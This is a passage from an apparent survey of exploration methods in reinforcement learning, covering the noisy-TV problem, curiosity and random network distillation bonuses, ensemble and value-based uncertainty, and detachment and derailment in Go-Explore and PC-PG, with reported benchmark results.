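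Burda and colleagues describe the general case, where the bonus is −log p and p is the probability the model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, the expected bonus still equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is. That is log 2, or 0.69, for the coin, and log 100, or 4.6, for a television that jumps to one of 100 channels. The agent therefore prefers the most random transition it can find. A model too weak to learn a pattern, or without the necessary information, produces the same error even when the environment is not truly random.

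A count-based bonus handles the coin well partly because the coin has only two outcomes. With static, every frame is new, so a bonus for new states never falls either. A bonus based on counts of state-action pairs would still fall if the agent always pressed the button in the same state, but this again requires a way to recognise that state.

### When the agent holds the remote control

Pathak and colleagues expected ICM to give no reward for inherently unpredictable states. Their white-noise test supports this only for noise that the agent cannot influence. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse and random features, although some runs eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

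When the agent has a remote control, a change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button, which helps the inverse model predict the action. The encoder processes the two frames separately, so the inverse model can detect a change only if different channels have different features. Training the inverse model therefore makes φ encode the channel, which the forward model then fails to predict.

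In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much random observations reduce exploration in MountainCar, a small control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Curiosity with inverse features covered 90.9% of the state space without this action and 12.8% with it.

Such traps also occur in unmodified games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and re-enters. A curious agent learned to go in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because its model could predict neither the new locations nor the explosions. The score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the agent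 explored less of the maze.

### States that the inverse model can merge

Inverse features can also leave out too much. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a ring of six states, where the agent can step forward, step back or stay. If the states are numbered 0 to 5, an encoder could keep only the remainder after division by 3, giving the same feature to states 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. A step forward raises the remainder by 1 (with 2 going to 0), a step back lowers it by 1 (with 0 going to 2), and staying leaves it unchanged. The inverse model can therefore identify every action without error, even though the features do not distinguish opposite sides of the ring.

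Now suppose the agent has tried all three actions in states 0, 1 and 2. The forward model has been trained on all nine combinations of feature and action, so it predicts every transition on the other side of the ring perfectly. The agent gets no bonus for going there, even if the only reward is in state 4. ICM's inverse loss allows it to merge these states but does not require it to.

The objection had already appeared in work on environments with a few hidden states and many possible observations. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with eight states and a random start, in which an inverse model merges the two final states. A policy trained to reach the merged state can then succeed every time while visiting only one of the two.

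Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, prove that this can happen even when the start and transitions are deterministic. An inverse model only compares states that the agent can reach from the same previous state. Their example is a combination lock with two correct tracks. The third state on each track is reachable only from the second state on the same track, so the model is never trained to distinguish the two third states. In their experiments with a ten-action lock, an algorithm that explored with inverse features did not solve the lock within 500,000 episodes at any length from 5 to 40 steps.

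Unlike ICM, that algorithm used the features to define separate states and trained a policy to reach each one. Misra and colleagues caution that their counterexamples concern the worst case and do not show that such methods fail in practice. ICM's results in Doom are consistent with this caution.

Lamb and colleagues propose a multi-step inverse model, which predicts the first action on the way to a state several steps later. In the ring, an agent that gets from state 0 to state 1 in two steps must first have stepped forward or stayed, while one that gets to state 4 must first have stepped back. The model therefore has to separate states 1 and 4. But this works only because the agent can stay in place. If it must move at every step, it can never reach two opposite states from the same starting state in the same number of steps, so the model doesn't have to separate them, however many steps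 it covers. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes this failure for periodic environments in general and a proposed repair that adds a forward model of the hidden state.

### Separating noise from ignorance

A bonus should reward only the part of the error that comes from ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, and the remedies for the noisy TV try to do this. For the coin, that part is 1/(4n). The constant 1/4 is noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty.

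Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state and the variance of its own error, and rewarded the agent with the squared error minus the predicted variance. In a grid world with a noisy TV that the agent could control, this agent explored almost as well as it did without the TV, while an agent rewarded with ordinary prediction error got stuck. The researchers warn that the variance estimate may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which is what an exploring agent collects.

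Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain once the model has finished learning. The bonus is the current error minus this predicted remaining error. They describe ICM as the special case that assumes no error will remain. Their method learned a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or RND did, but they tested it only in a small grid world.

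For the coin, a perfect version of either method gives a bonus of 1/(4n). This is equivalent to a count bonus proportional to 1/n, which shrinks too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's own answer, also from 1991, was to reward a decrease in error instead of the error itself. In the coin example, after n tosses, the next toss reduces the expected error by 1/(4n) − 1/(4(n+1)), which is only about 0.002 when n = 10.

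This decrease is hard to measure properly. The version that Bhaskara and Wang describe compares the error on one transition before and after the model trains on it. Suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest toss. The squared error on that toss then always drops by 19%, even though the model has learned nothing about the next one. The agent keeps receiving about 0.05 per toss forever, which is a fifth of the reward it would get from raw prediction error. A lower learning rate would reduce this further.

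Hou and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors only on transitions the model has not yet trained on. A second network predicts the error the previous version of the model would have made, and the bonus is the logarithm of this prediction minus the logarithm of the current model's error. If the noise is Gaussian, the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained. The table gives coverage in their MountainCar experiment, averaged over five runs.

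| Bonus | Without the noise action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but it explored less than two of the other methods without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, since the spread around its average was 14.6 points.

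### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain, which Bellemare and colleagues linked to pseudo-counts, can also measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the environment's transitions. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, another toss barely changes those beliefs. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats this information gain as the theoretically optimal objective and tests how well simpler rewards approximate it. It studies models that learn from the data in their input, without changing their weights. In general environments, such a model's prediction errors are not enough to compute learning progress, because that requires testing the model again on transitions it has already seen.

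Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates information gain with a network that has a probability distribution over its weights. In the Doom task with the vest 270 steps away, adding VIME to TRPO raised the average score from 26.0% to 46.1%. Pathak and colleagues compared this with 100% for ICM, but ICM used A3C and the VIME figures came from another group's experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

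Ensemble disagreement, which Pathak and two colleagues proposed in 2019, is a simpler approximation. The agent trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as its bonus. If each model sees a different sample of the coin tosses, their predictions differ at first but all approach one half, so the bonus shrinks toward zero even though no model can predict the next toss. The variance is about 1/(4n), the same as the error with the noise removed. In the MountainCar experiment, disagreement explored as well as inverse features when there was no noise, and it kept two thirds of its coverage when noise was added. The main drawback is the computation needed to train several models.

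### Predicting latent states without an inverse model

BYOL-Explore, introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2022, drops the inverse model. A network learns to predict its own later features, and the prediction error both trains the features and serves as the exploration bonus. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which helps prevent the encoder from giving every observation the same features. Lamb and colleagues say that methods that predict latent states this way perform well but do not guarantee that the features capture everything the agent can control, an objection that also applies to ICM's features.

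Random network distillation takes a different approach to the noisy TV: it does not predict the next state at all.

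## How does random network distillation measure novelty, and is it a count?

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a prediction problem whose answers never change. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks that each turn an observation into a vector. The target f has random weights, which stay fixed. The predictor f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent collects. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the observation the agent has just reached:

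bonus = ‖f̂(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The target's output has no meaning of its own. The method works because networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so a large error on an observation suggests that the agent has seen few like it.

Burda and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and one other digit, which stood for rare ones. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the second digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. A powerful enough optimiser could make the bonus useless by finding a predictor identical to the target, which would make no errors even on things the agent has never seen. In this test, ordinary gradient descent did not find such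 a predictor.

### Which errors RND removes

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

1. The predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. The quantity to predict is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

A predictor can have high error because it has trained on few similar observations, because its target is random given its input, because it cannot represent the target, or because optimization fails to find the best fit. Only the first cause indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) removes the second because the target's output depends only on the observation, which the predictor also receives. It removes the third if the two networks have the same architecture, since the predictor can then represent the target exactly, but optimization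 error remains.

If the agent tosses a coin, the target has one fixed output for heads and one for tails, and the predictor soon learns both. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked, therefore called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This claim is convincing for a coin or a television with 100 channels, but with static every frame is new, so the prediction error falls only as far as the predictor generalises to static it has not seen.

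For comparison, Burda and colleagues trained an agent whose predictor predicted the random features of the next frame from the current frame and action. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so near a doorway the next room is unpredictable, as in the noisy-TV problem.

### Normalisation and two value functions

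Because the target's weights are fixed, it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, and if they are poorly scaled, its output barely varies between frames. RND therefore subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The initial estimates of the mean and standard deviation come from an agent taking random actions. The size of the prediction errors also varies greatly between games and during training, so RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses.

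If the intrinsic return stops when a game ends, an agent that dies loses all its future bonuses, so it may avoid a risky jump towards a room it has never seen. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They still stopped the return from the game's own reward at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

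The value network therefore has two outputs, V_E for the game's reward and V_I for the bonus, and the agent uses their sum. Each output can also have its own discount factor. Raising the discount factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the bonus's discount factor lowered them. When both returns stopped at the end of the game, using two outputs gave no benefit.

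### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Most experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for a total of 1.97 billion frames. That is more than a year of continuous play, and about 20 times as much as the pseudo-count agent had in 2016. The agent learned its policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

With no reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. It also scored points, because it had to pick up keys to reach new rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. They did not keep scoring that high, because picking up a key stops producing a bonus once that event is familiar.

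The table gives average scores at the end of training for agents that also received the game's reward.

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Next-frame prediction | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
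| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

PPO without a bonus scored about as much on Montezuma's Revenge as the pseudo-count agent had after 50 million frames. Burda and colleagues note that even a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, so an agent with billions of frames has many early successes to learn from. RND's score was still more than three times PPO's.

With 1,024 copies of the game, the average score rose to 10,070. One of ten longer runs with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, scoring 17,500. OpenAI reported that small implementation details could determine whether an agent passed the level or never left the first room.

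Success was so rare because the agent has to save two keys for the two locked doors in front of the level's final room. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut and forgo the points for opening them. The bonus seldom made up for those points. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

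"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also reports that an agent that had collected every reward it could reliably get would often start taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments may be rare in its experience because they are hard to reach and survive, which would keep the prediction error high.

### How fast the bonus shrinks

A count-based bonus shrinks at a known rate. According to Fang and colleagues, the rate at which RND's bonus shrinks is not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns. The following calculation illustrates a much simpler setting and does not describe the deep agent.

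Suppose each state has a one-hot input, a vector with a single 1 in that state's own position, and the predictor is linear. What it learns about one state then has no effect on the others. For one state, let g be the target's output and w₀ the predictor's initial output. Ridge regression fits the data while penalising changes from the starting point. After n visits, it chooses the output w that minimises

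n(w − g)² + λ(w − w₀)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w − g = (w₀ − g) · λ/(n + λ). The bonus is therefore its initial value times (λ/(n + λ))².

If the predictor instead takes one plain gradient step per visit, each step removes a fixed fraction α of the remaining gap, so the bonus falls geometrically, as (1 − α)²ⁿ after n visits. In the table, both RND bonuses start at 1 before the first visit.

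| Visits | Count bonus, 1/√n | Ridge, λ = 1 | Gradient steps, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Kolter and Ng's result implies that both bonuses shrink too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. After 100 pulls of the risky arm in their bandit, the ridge bonus would be 0.0001, far too small to bring the agent back after an unlucky start. Taking the square root of the error does not help, because the ridge bonus would still shrink as 1/n and the other bonus would still shrink geometrically.

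The difference arises because the target's output contains no noise. One visit to a state gives the exact value of g there, so any error that remains afterward comes from the penalty or from slow training. In the tabular proofs, the agent needs many visits because rewards and transitions are random, and an average of n samples has an error of order 1/√n.

The predictor network uses the same weights for every state, so training on one frame also changes its error on others. Experimenters can also control how fast the bonus shrinks by choosing how many frames to train on, whereas a visit count would include every frame. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on a random quarter of the frames with 128 copies of the game and on one frame in 32 with 1,024, to keep the bonus from shrinking faster in the larger runs.

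Running normalisation divides every bonus by the same number, so it leaves the ratios between states unchanged and does not fix the rate either. In the ridge example, a state with 10 visits gets 84 times the bonus of a state with 100, whereas 1/√n would give it about 3 times as much. Normalisation does change the size of the bonus relative to the game's reward. As errors shrink throughout the game, RND divides by a smaller number, which keeps the bonus larger than it would otherwise be.

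How much larger depends on how the running estimate weights old data. If it weights all past steps equally, the large early bonuses stay in it, so the divisor falls no faster than about 1/√t over t steps. For a state the agent visits at a constant rate, the normalised ridge bonus would still shrink as 1/n^1.5. An estimate that discounts old data would keep the typical bonus at a constant size, and the agent would keep pursuing the largest remaining errors even after all of them had become trivial.

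### Making the target noisy

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao et al., 2024) describes two inconsistencies in RND's bonus. Before training, the bonus differs between states even though the agent has seen none of them. After training, it does not match how often each state appears in the data.

Their method, DRND, has N fixed random targets and picks one at random on each visit. The best prediction after n visits is the average of the outputs drawn so far. Let μ be the mean output of the N targets and v their variance. The square of this average has an expected value of μ² + v/n, so

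(f̂² − μ²)/v

has an expected value of 1/n. DRND's bonus is a weighted sum of the square root of this fraction and an RND-style error, ‖f̂ − μ‖². The coin-flip method is a special case of the first part, with +1 and −1 as the only targets. Its mean is zero, so its fraction is never negative. With other targets, unlucky draws can make the fraction negative, and it then has no real square root.

Yang and colleagues compared the bonuses with 1/√n on 100 random data sets. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND, with a spread of about 0.04 around each. DRND also made the bonuses more uniform before training. In the linear case, however, their formula makes the initial differences proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets, so adding targets cannot reduce them by more than half.

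Fang and colleagues bound the bonus in Random Distribution Distillation, their noisy-target method, by the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the noise divided by n, the number of visits, and the second is the gap between the current predictor and one that has fully learned from all n visits. RND has no noise, so only the gap remains, and the rate at which it shrinks is unknown. When Fang and colleagues gave five states the same number of visits, RND's bonuses differed markedly between them, while their own method's bonuses stayed closer to 1/n. In their Atari comparison, Random Distribution Distillation beat DRND's score of 6,829 on Montezuma's Revenge but scored 3,342 on Gravitar, below DRND's 3,875.

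### RND as the spread of an ensemble

Burda and colleagues also interpret RND without using counts. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer had proposed measuring uncertainty with an ensemble whose members each add a trainable network to a fixed random network, called a randomised prior function. Training fits every sum to the data, so the members agree where there are data. Elsewhere, training does not cancel out the random networks, so the members disagree.

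If every label in the data is zero, each trainable network must learn the negative of the random network it is paired with, which is the same task as RND except for the sign. Each output of the RND networks then corresponds to one member of the ensemble, and the average squared error estimates the variance of the members' predictions.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove an exact relationship between distillation error and ensemble variance for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. If all the networks share an architecture and start from independent random weights, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The factor of one half is needed because both the predictor and the target contribute randomness. The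 theorem is only an approximation for the finite networks in an Atari agent, because they learn new features during training and infinitely wide networks do not.

The theorem also implies that a fully trained RND of this kind does not count visits. Its formula gives zero error at every training point, whether the agent has visited it once or 10,000 times. The bonus depends on how well the data determine the network's output at a state, and without noise a single visit determines it completely.

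Suppose the observations in the one-hot example are noisy, and let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. After n visits, the Bayesian variance is λ/(n + λ) times its initial value, and the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n. The ridge bonus is the square of the factor λ/(n + λ), or the fourth power of the ratio of the standard deviation to its initial value.

### Sampling a value function

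RND's bonus reaches the agent only after it has visited a state. Value functions can represent uncertainty about an action before the agent tries it. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) introduced randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the agent adds random noise to every reward it has recorded.
2. It fits a value function to the altered data by least squares, working backwards from the last time step and pulling the fit towards a random draw from its prior.
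3. It acts greedily on this value function until the episode ends.

After n trials of an action, the average of the n noise terms has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks at the same rate as a count bonus. The Bellman equation carries the noise backwards, so uncertainty about a distant state affects the first action. Amin and colleagues explain that the agent commits to one random strategy per episode, as in PSRL, but that RLSVI draws a value function instead of a complete MDP.

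*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves a regret bound for tabular RLSVI that does not average over a prior. Osband and colleagues call their own tabular bound "a sanity check" because they designed RLSVI for problems that require generalisation.

Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and two colleagues introduced in 2016, is a deep counterpart. It keeps several value functions, trains each on a different random sample of the data, and follows one of them for a whole episode. This works less well when rewards are sparse, because if the agent has only received rewards of zero, every sample contains only zeros and the value functions can all converge to zero. Randomised prior functions keep them different in states the agent has not visited.

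### Value bonuses and the DeepSea test

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea of a random target to value functions. They draw a fixed random function fᵢ(s, a) and define an artificial reward for which it is the correct value function:

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γfᵢ(s′, a′)

In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, each term cancels part of the next, and only fᵢ(s, a) is left. A predictor f̂ᵢ learns from these rewards with the same kind of Bellman update as the agent's main value function Q, and its exact error is known throughout. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

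Q(s, a) + c · maxᵢ |f̂ᵢ(s, a) − fᵢ(s, a)|

where c scales the bonus. An untried action usually has a large error, so it gets a bonus before the first visit. A predictor's error at one state also includes its errors at the states that follow, so the bonus stays high on the way to an unfamiliar region.

Wahab and colleagues tested this method, called VBE, on DeepSea, a benchmark based on the deep-sea example. They removed the rewards and counted the cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. VBE visited every reachable cell on every grid size tested, including all 1,275 on the 50 × 50 grid. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones. On the largest grid, every method quickly reached about 300 cells, after which RND found few new ones. A variant of VBE that learned the random functions directly, without Bellman updates, also failed to cover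 the grid.

RND failed partly because this test paired it with Double DQN. With PPO, it covered much more of the grid, though still not all of it. In an appendix experiment with linear value functions, RND outperformed VBE when the value updates assumed that the agent would keep following its bonus-seeking policy. On six Atari games, VBE did better than Bootstrapped DQN and about as well as RND over three runs of 25 million steps.

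### DEVOTE

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, investigated why such methods work in some environments and fail in others. One reason is the shape of the random prior. The usual random networks are close to linear over the range of the data, so cancelling them at a few points also cancels them between those points. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, instead uses sums of random cosine waves. A length scale sets how quickly the waves vary, and therefore how far an input must be from the data before uncertainty can reappear.

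On eight standard regression data sets, this improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs from 0.749 to 0.844, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not improve predictions of the size of the errors, for which a plain ensemble did best, with a correlation of 0.30 against 0.18.

A prior inside the value function also acts as an extra random reward, which interferes with learning the real one. DEVOTE therefore trains three separate networks. The first learns the value of the environment's reward. The second learns to cancel the prior on visited state-action pairs, and the part it fails to cancel is the novelty signal. The third learns the discounted sum of future novelty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that RND already has this structure. Its prediction error is the part of a random function that training has not yet cancelled, and V_I estimates the sum of future errors.

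Each method ran five times in each environment. Without rewards, DEVOTE matched the best competitor on a 50 × 50 DeepSea and covered more than any competitor in a spiral maze and in a simulated running task called Cheetah. RND explored better than an agent with no bonus on DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in the maze. DEVOTE also earned the most reward in two robot tasks. In one, a simulated ant had to get around a wall, and RND solved this too. In the other, which required moving a cube to a target, RND explored less than the agent with no bonus.

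The results depend on tuning the length scale, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose for each environment after a preliminary comparison of exploration performance. The best values ranged from 1 in the maze to 7.5 in Cheetah. The length scale hardly mattered on DeepSea, because almost any random function can distinguish the cells from their one-hot inputs. DeepSea therefore tests whether an agent can plan towards distant novelty, but not whether its bonus generalises sensibly. DEVOTE has no theoretical guarantee and was not tested on images.

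DEVOTE also uses partial resets, because its networks can stop adapting as the frontier moves. Every 250,000 steps, it moves the weights of the exploration policy and of the network that predicts future novelty halfway towards new random values. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested such resets in a U-shaped maze, where the agent has to explore one arm and then the other. In the runs they show, after 500,000 steps the agent with resets had entered the second arm, while the agent without them was still in the part it had already explored.

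## Why do agents driven by bonuses lose track of unexplored areas?

E3 can always plan a route back to the frontier, because it keeps a model of every transition it has learned. Most deep agents keep no such model and rely on a policy, which changes with every update, and a bonus, which shrinks in the areas they visit. If the policy stops visiting a half-explored area, the agent may have nothing left to lead it back.

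### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) describes two forms of this failure. Detachment occurs when the agent loses track of a frontier where plenty of bonus remains. Derailment occurs when the agent has a reason to return to a promising state, but its random actions stop it from getting there.

Suppose an agent starts every episode between two corridors, each 100 states long.

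1. By chance, it goes west first and learns to walk halfway along. The bonus on that half is now almost gone, while the other half is untouched.
2. A few random actions take it into the east corridor, where every state is new. The east now pays better, so the policy shifts towards it.
3. The agent explores the east corridor to the end.
4. Little bonus remains near the start in either direction. To reach the untouched half of the west corridor, the agent would have to cross 50 familiar states, and it may no longer know how.

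Detachment takes more than a faded bonus, since the bonus fades for tabular agents too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that lies 50 steps away still adds 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, to the value of going west. A table keeps that value while the agent is in the east. A neural network uses the same weights for both corridors, so training on the east can overwrite what it learned about the west, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Storing old experience could prevent this, but only if the store is large enough to still hold the western data when the agent needs them.

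Derailment happens when dithering, or taking random actions to explore, knocks an agent off its route to the frontier. An agent with an exploration bonus usually still relies on random actions to find new states, and it takes them on the way to the frontier as well as beyond it. If the route needs 200 exact actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent reaches the frontier in about 13% of attempts. At 5%, it gets there about once in 30,000 attempts.

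Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesized that detachment and derailment explained why bonuses had done so poorly on the hardest Atari games. The games are a poor test of this hypothesis because an agent can fail at a game for many other reasons.

### A test with two locks

In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) built a much cleaner example, called the bidirectional combination lock. The agent's first action takes it into one of two locks of length H. At each step, one of ten actions is correct and the other nine lead to an inescapable dead state. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent cannot tell which lock has the larger reward until it has reached both ends. Each correct step also carries a penalty of 1/H, so an agent that looks only at immediate reward learns to head for the dead state.

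The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each agent learned to collect the larger reward.

| Agent | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain PPO failed to get past the penalty in any lock longer than two steps. With RND, the agent got past it and reached the end of one lock, even when random play would have needed around 10¹⁵ episodes. But the policy then quickly became deterministic and never went back to explore the other lock, so the agent found the larger reward only if it had happened to pick the right lock first. Its success rate therefore stays near one half as the locks get longer.

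The RND agent failed because it did not return to areas it had left unexplored. Recognising new states was not the difficulty, because every agent received the current lock, state and time step as separate one-hot inputs, which is nearly a tabular representation.

### A cover made of old policies

PC-PG, short for Policy Cover-Policy Gradient, avoids this by keeping its old policies. Together they form a policy cover, a set of policies that between them reach every reachable state with reasonable probability. The algorithm builds this set one policy at a time:

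1. The agent runs the policies it has so far and records which state-action pairs they reach.
2. It assigns a bonus to every pair that they have rarely reached.
3. It trains a new policy to maximise reward plus bonus. To choose a starting point for training, it follows a randomly chosen old policy for a random number of steps, and the new policy takes over from there.
4. It adds the new policy to the cover.

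In the corridor example, the policy that walks halfway west stays in the cover after the agent has moved east, so some later training still starts at the western frontier.

The bonus in the theoretical version is all or nothing:

b(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) if φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

Here φ(s, a) is a vector of features, and the matrix Σ records which combinations of features the cover has visited. In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature and the left side is roughly proportional to 1/n(s, a), so the condition holds when the visit count n(s, a) is below a threshold, as in R-max. PC-PG also treats a state as known once none of its actions has a bonus. In an unknown state, it picks at random among the actions that have one.

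Unlike R-max, PC-PG has no model to plan in, so it has to run its old policies in the real environment each time it returns to the frontier, which takes extra experience. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that it needs only a polynomial number of samples in tabular MDPs and in MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Unlike the agent in the theorem, the one in the experiment trained with PPO and used φᵀΣ⁻¹φ itself as a smooth bonus.

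### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, stores states instead of policies. Its archive resembles the notebook that opened the lock in 21 episodes. To keep the archive to a manageable size, it groups similar frames into cells. In the 2019 version, a cell was a frame shrunk to 11 × 8 grey pixels with a handful of brightness levels. The exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that the agent has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones.
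2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game emulator.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, along with the route to it. If the agent reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored route.

The archive prevents detachment, and returning without random actions prevents derailment. This phase uses no neural network, yet it completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames. In 51 of those 57 runs, the best route exploited a bug that keeps the player in a room where valuable gems appear endlessly. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before continuing.

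The exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase, robustification, turns it into a policy that can cope with randomness. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and trains with PPO until it scores at least as well as the route did from there. Its starting point then moves a little earlier and the training repeats, until the agent starts from the beginning. Training on a single route succeeded in 40% of attempts, but with ten routes at once, all five attempts succeeded.

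*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports the following average scores for an improved version. In the rows with domain knowledge, a cell consists of the player's room and position, plus the level and the keys in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken frames | 43,791 | 6,954 |
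| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Pitfall! has many small penalties and only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, so ordinary agents learn to stand still. Go-Explore did much better than RND on both games even without domain knowledge, but adding that knowledge multiplied its score by about 40 on one game and 15 on the other. An archive, like a pseudo-count, depends on which states it treats as the same.

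A simulated robot arm provided a more controlled comparison. The arm received a reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore soon found successful routes to all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus over the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. But only Go-Explore could restore saved states in this test.

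### Is resetting the simulator fair?

The scores were controversial because most competing agents had to deal with random disturbances throughout training, whereas Go-Explore explored a deterministic game that it could rewind at will. Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that a robot that will train in a simulator anyway only has to be reliable once it leaves, so it might as well use everything the simulator offers. They made no claims about agents that must learn in the real world, without a simulator.

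The 2021 policy-based version of Go-Explore never restores a saved state, and it learns with the environment's randomness switched on. To return to a cell, the agent follows a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the target as an input, along the sequence of cells that led there before. It scored far higher than earlier agents, so Go-Explore's success doesn't depend entirely on resets. But it reached only about 20% of the reset-based version's score on Pitfall! and 6% on Montezuma's Revenge. The published test also used domain knowledge, so it doesn't show how well the agent would do without both resets and domain knowledge.

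The policy also helped the agent explore after it returned to a cell. The agent then chose at random between taking random actions and using its policy to reach further goals. It found more than four times as many new cells with the policy as with random actions, because an agent that has learned to jump over one obstacle does not have to rediscover the jump at the next.

### What resets buy in theory

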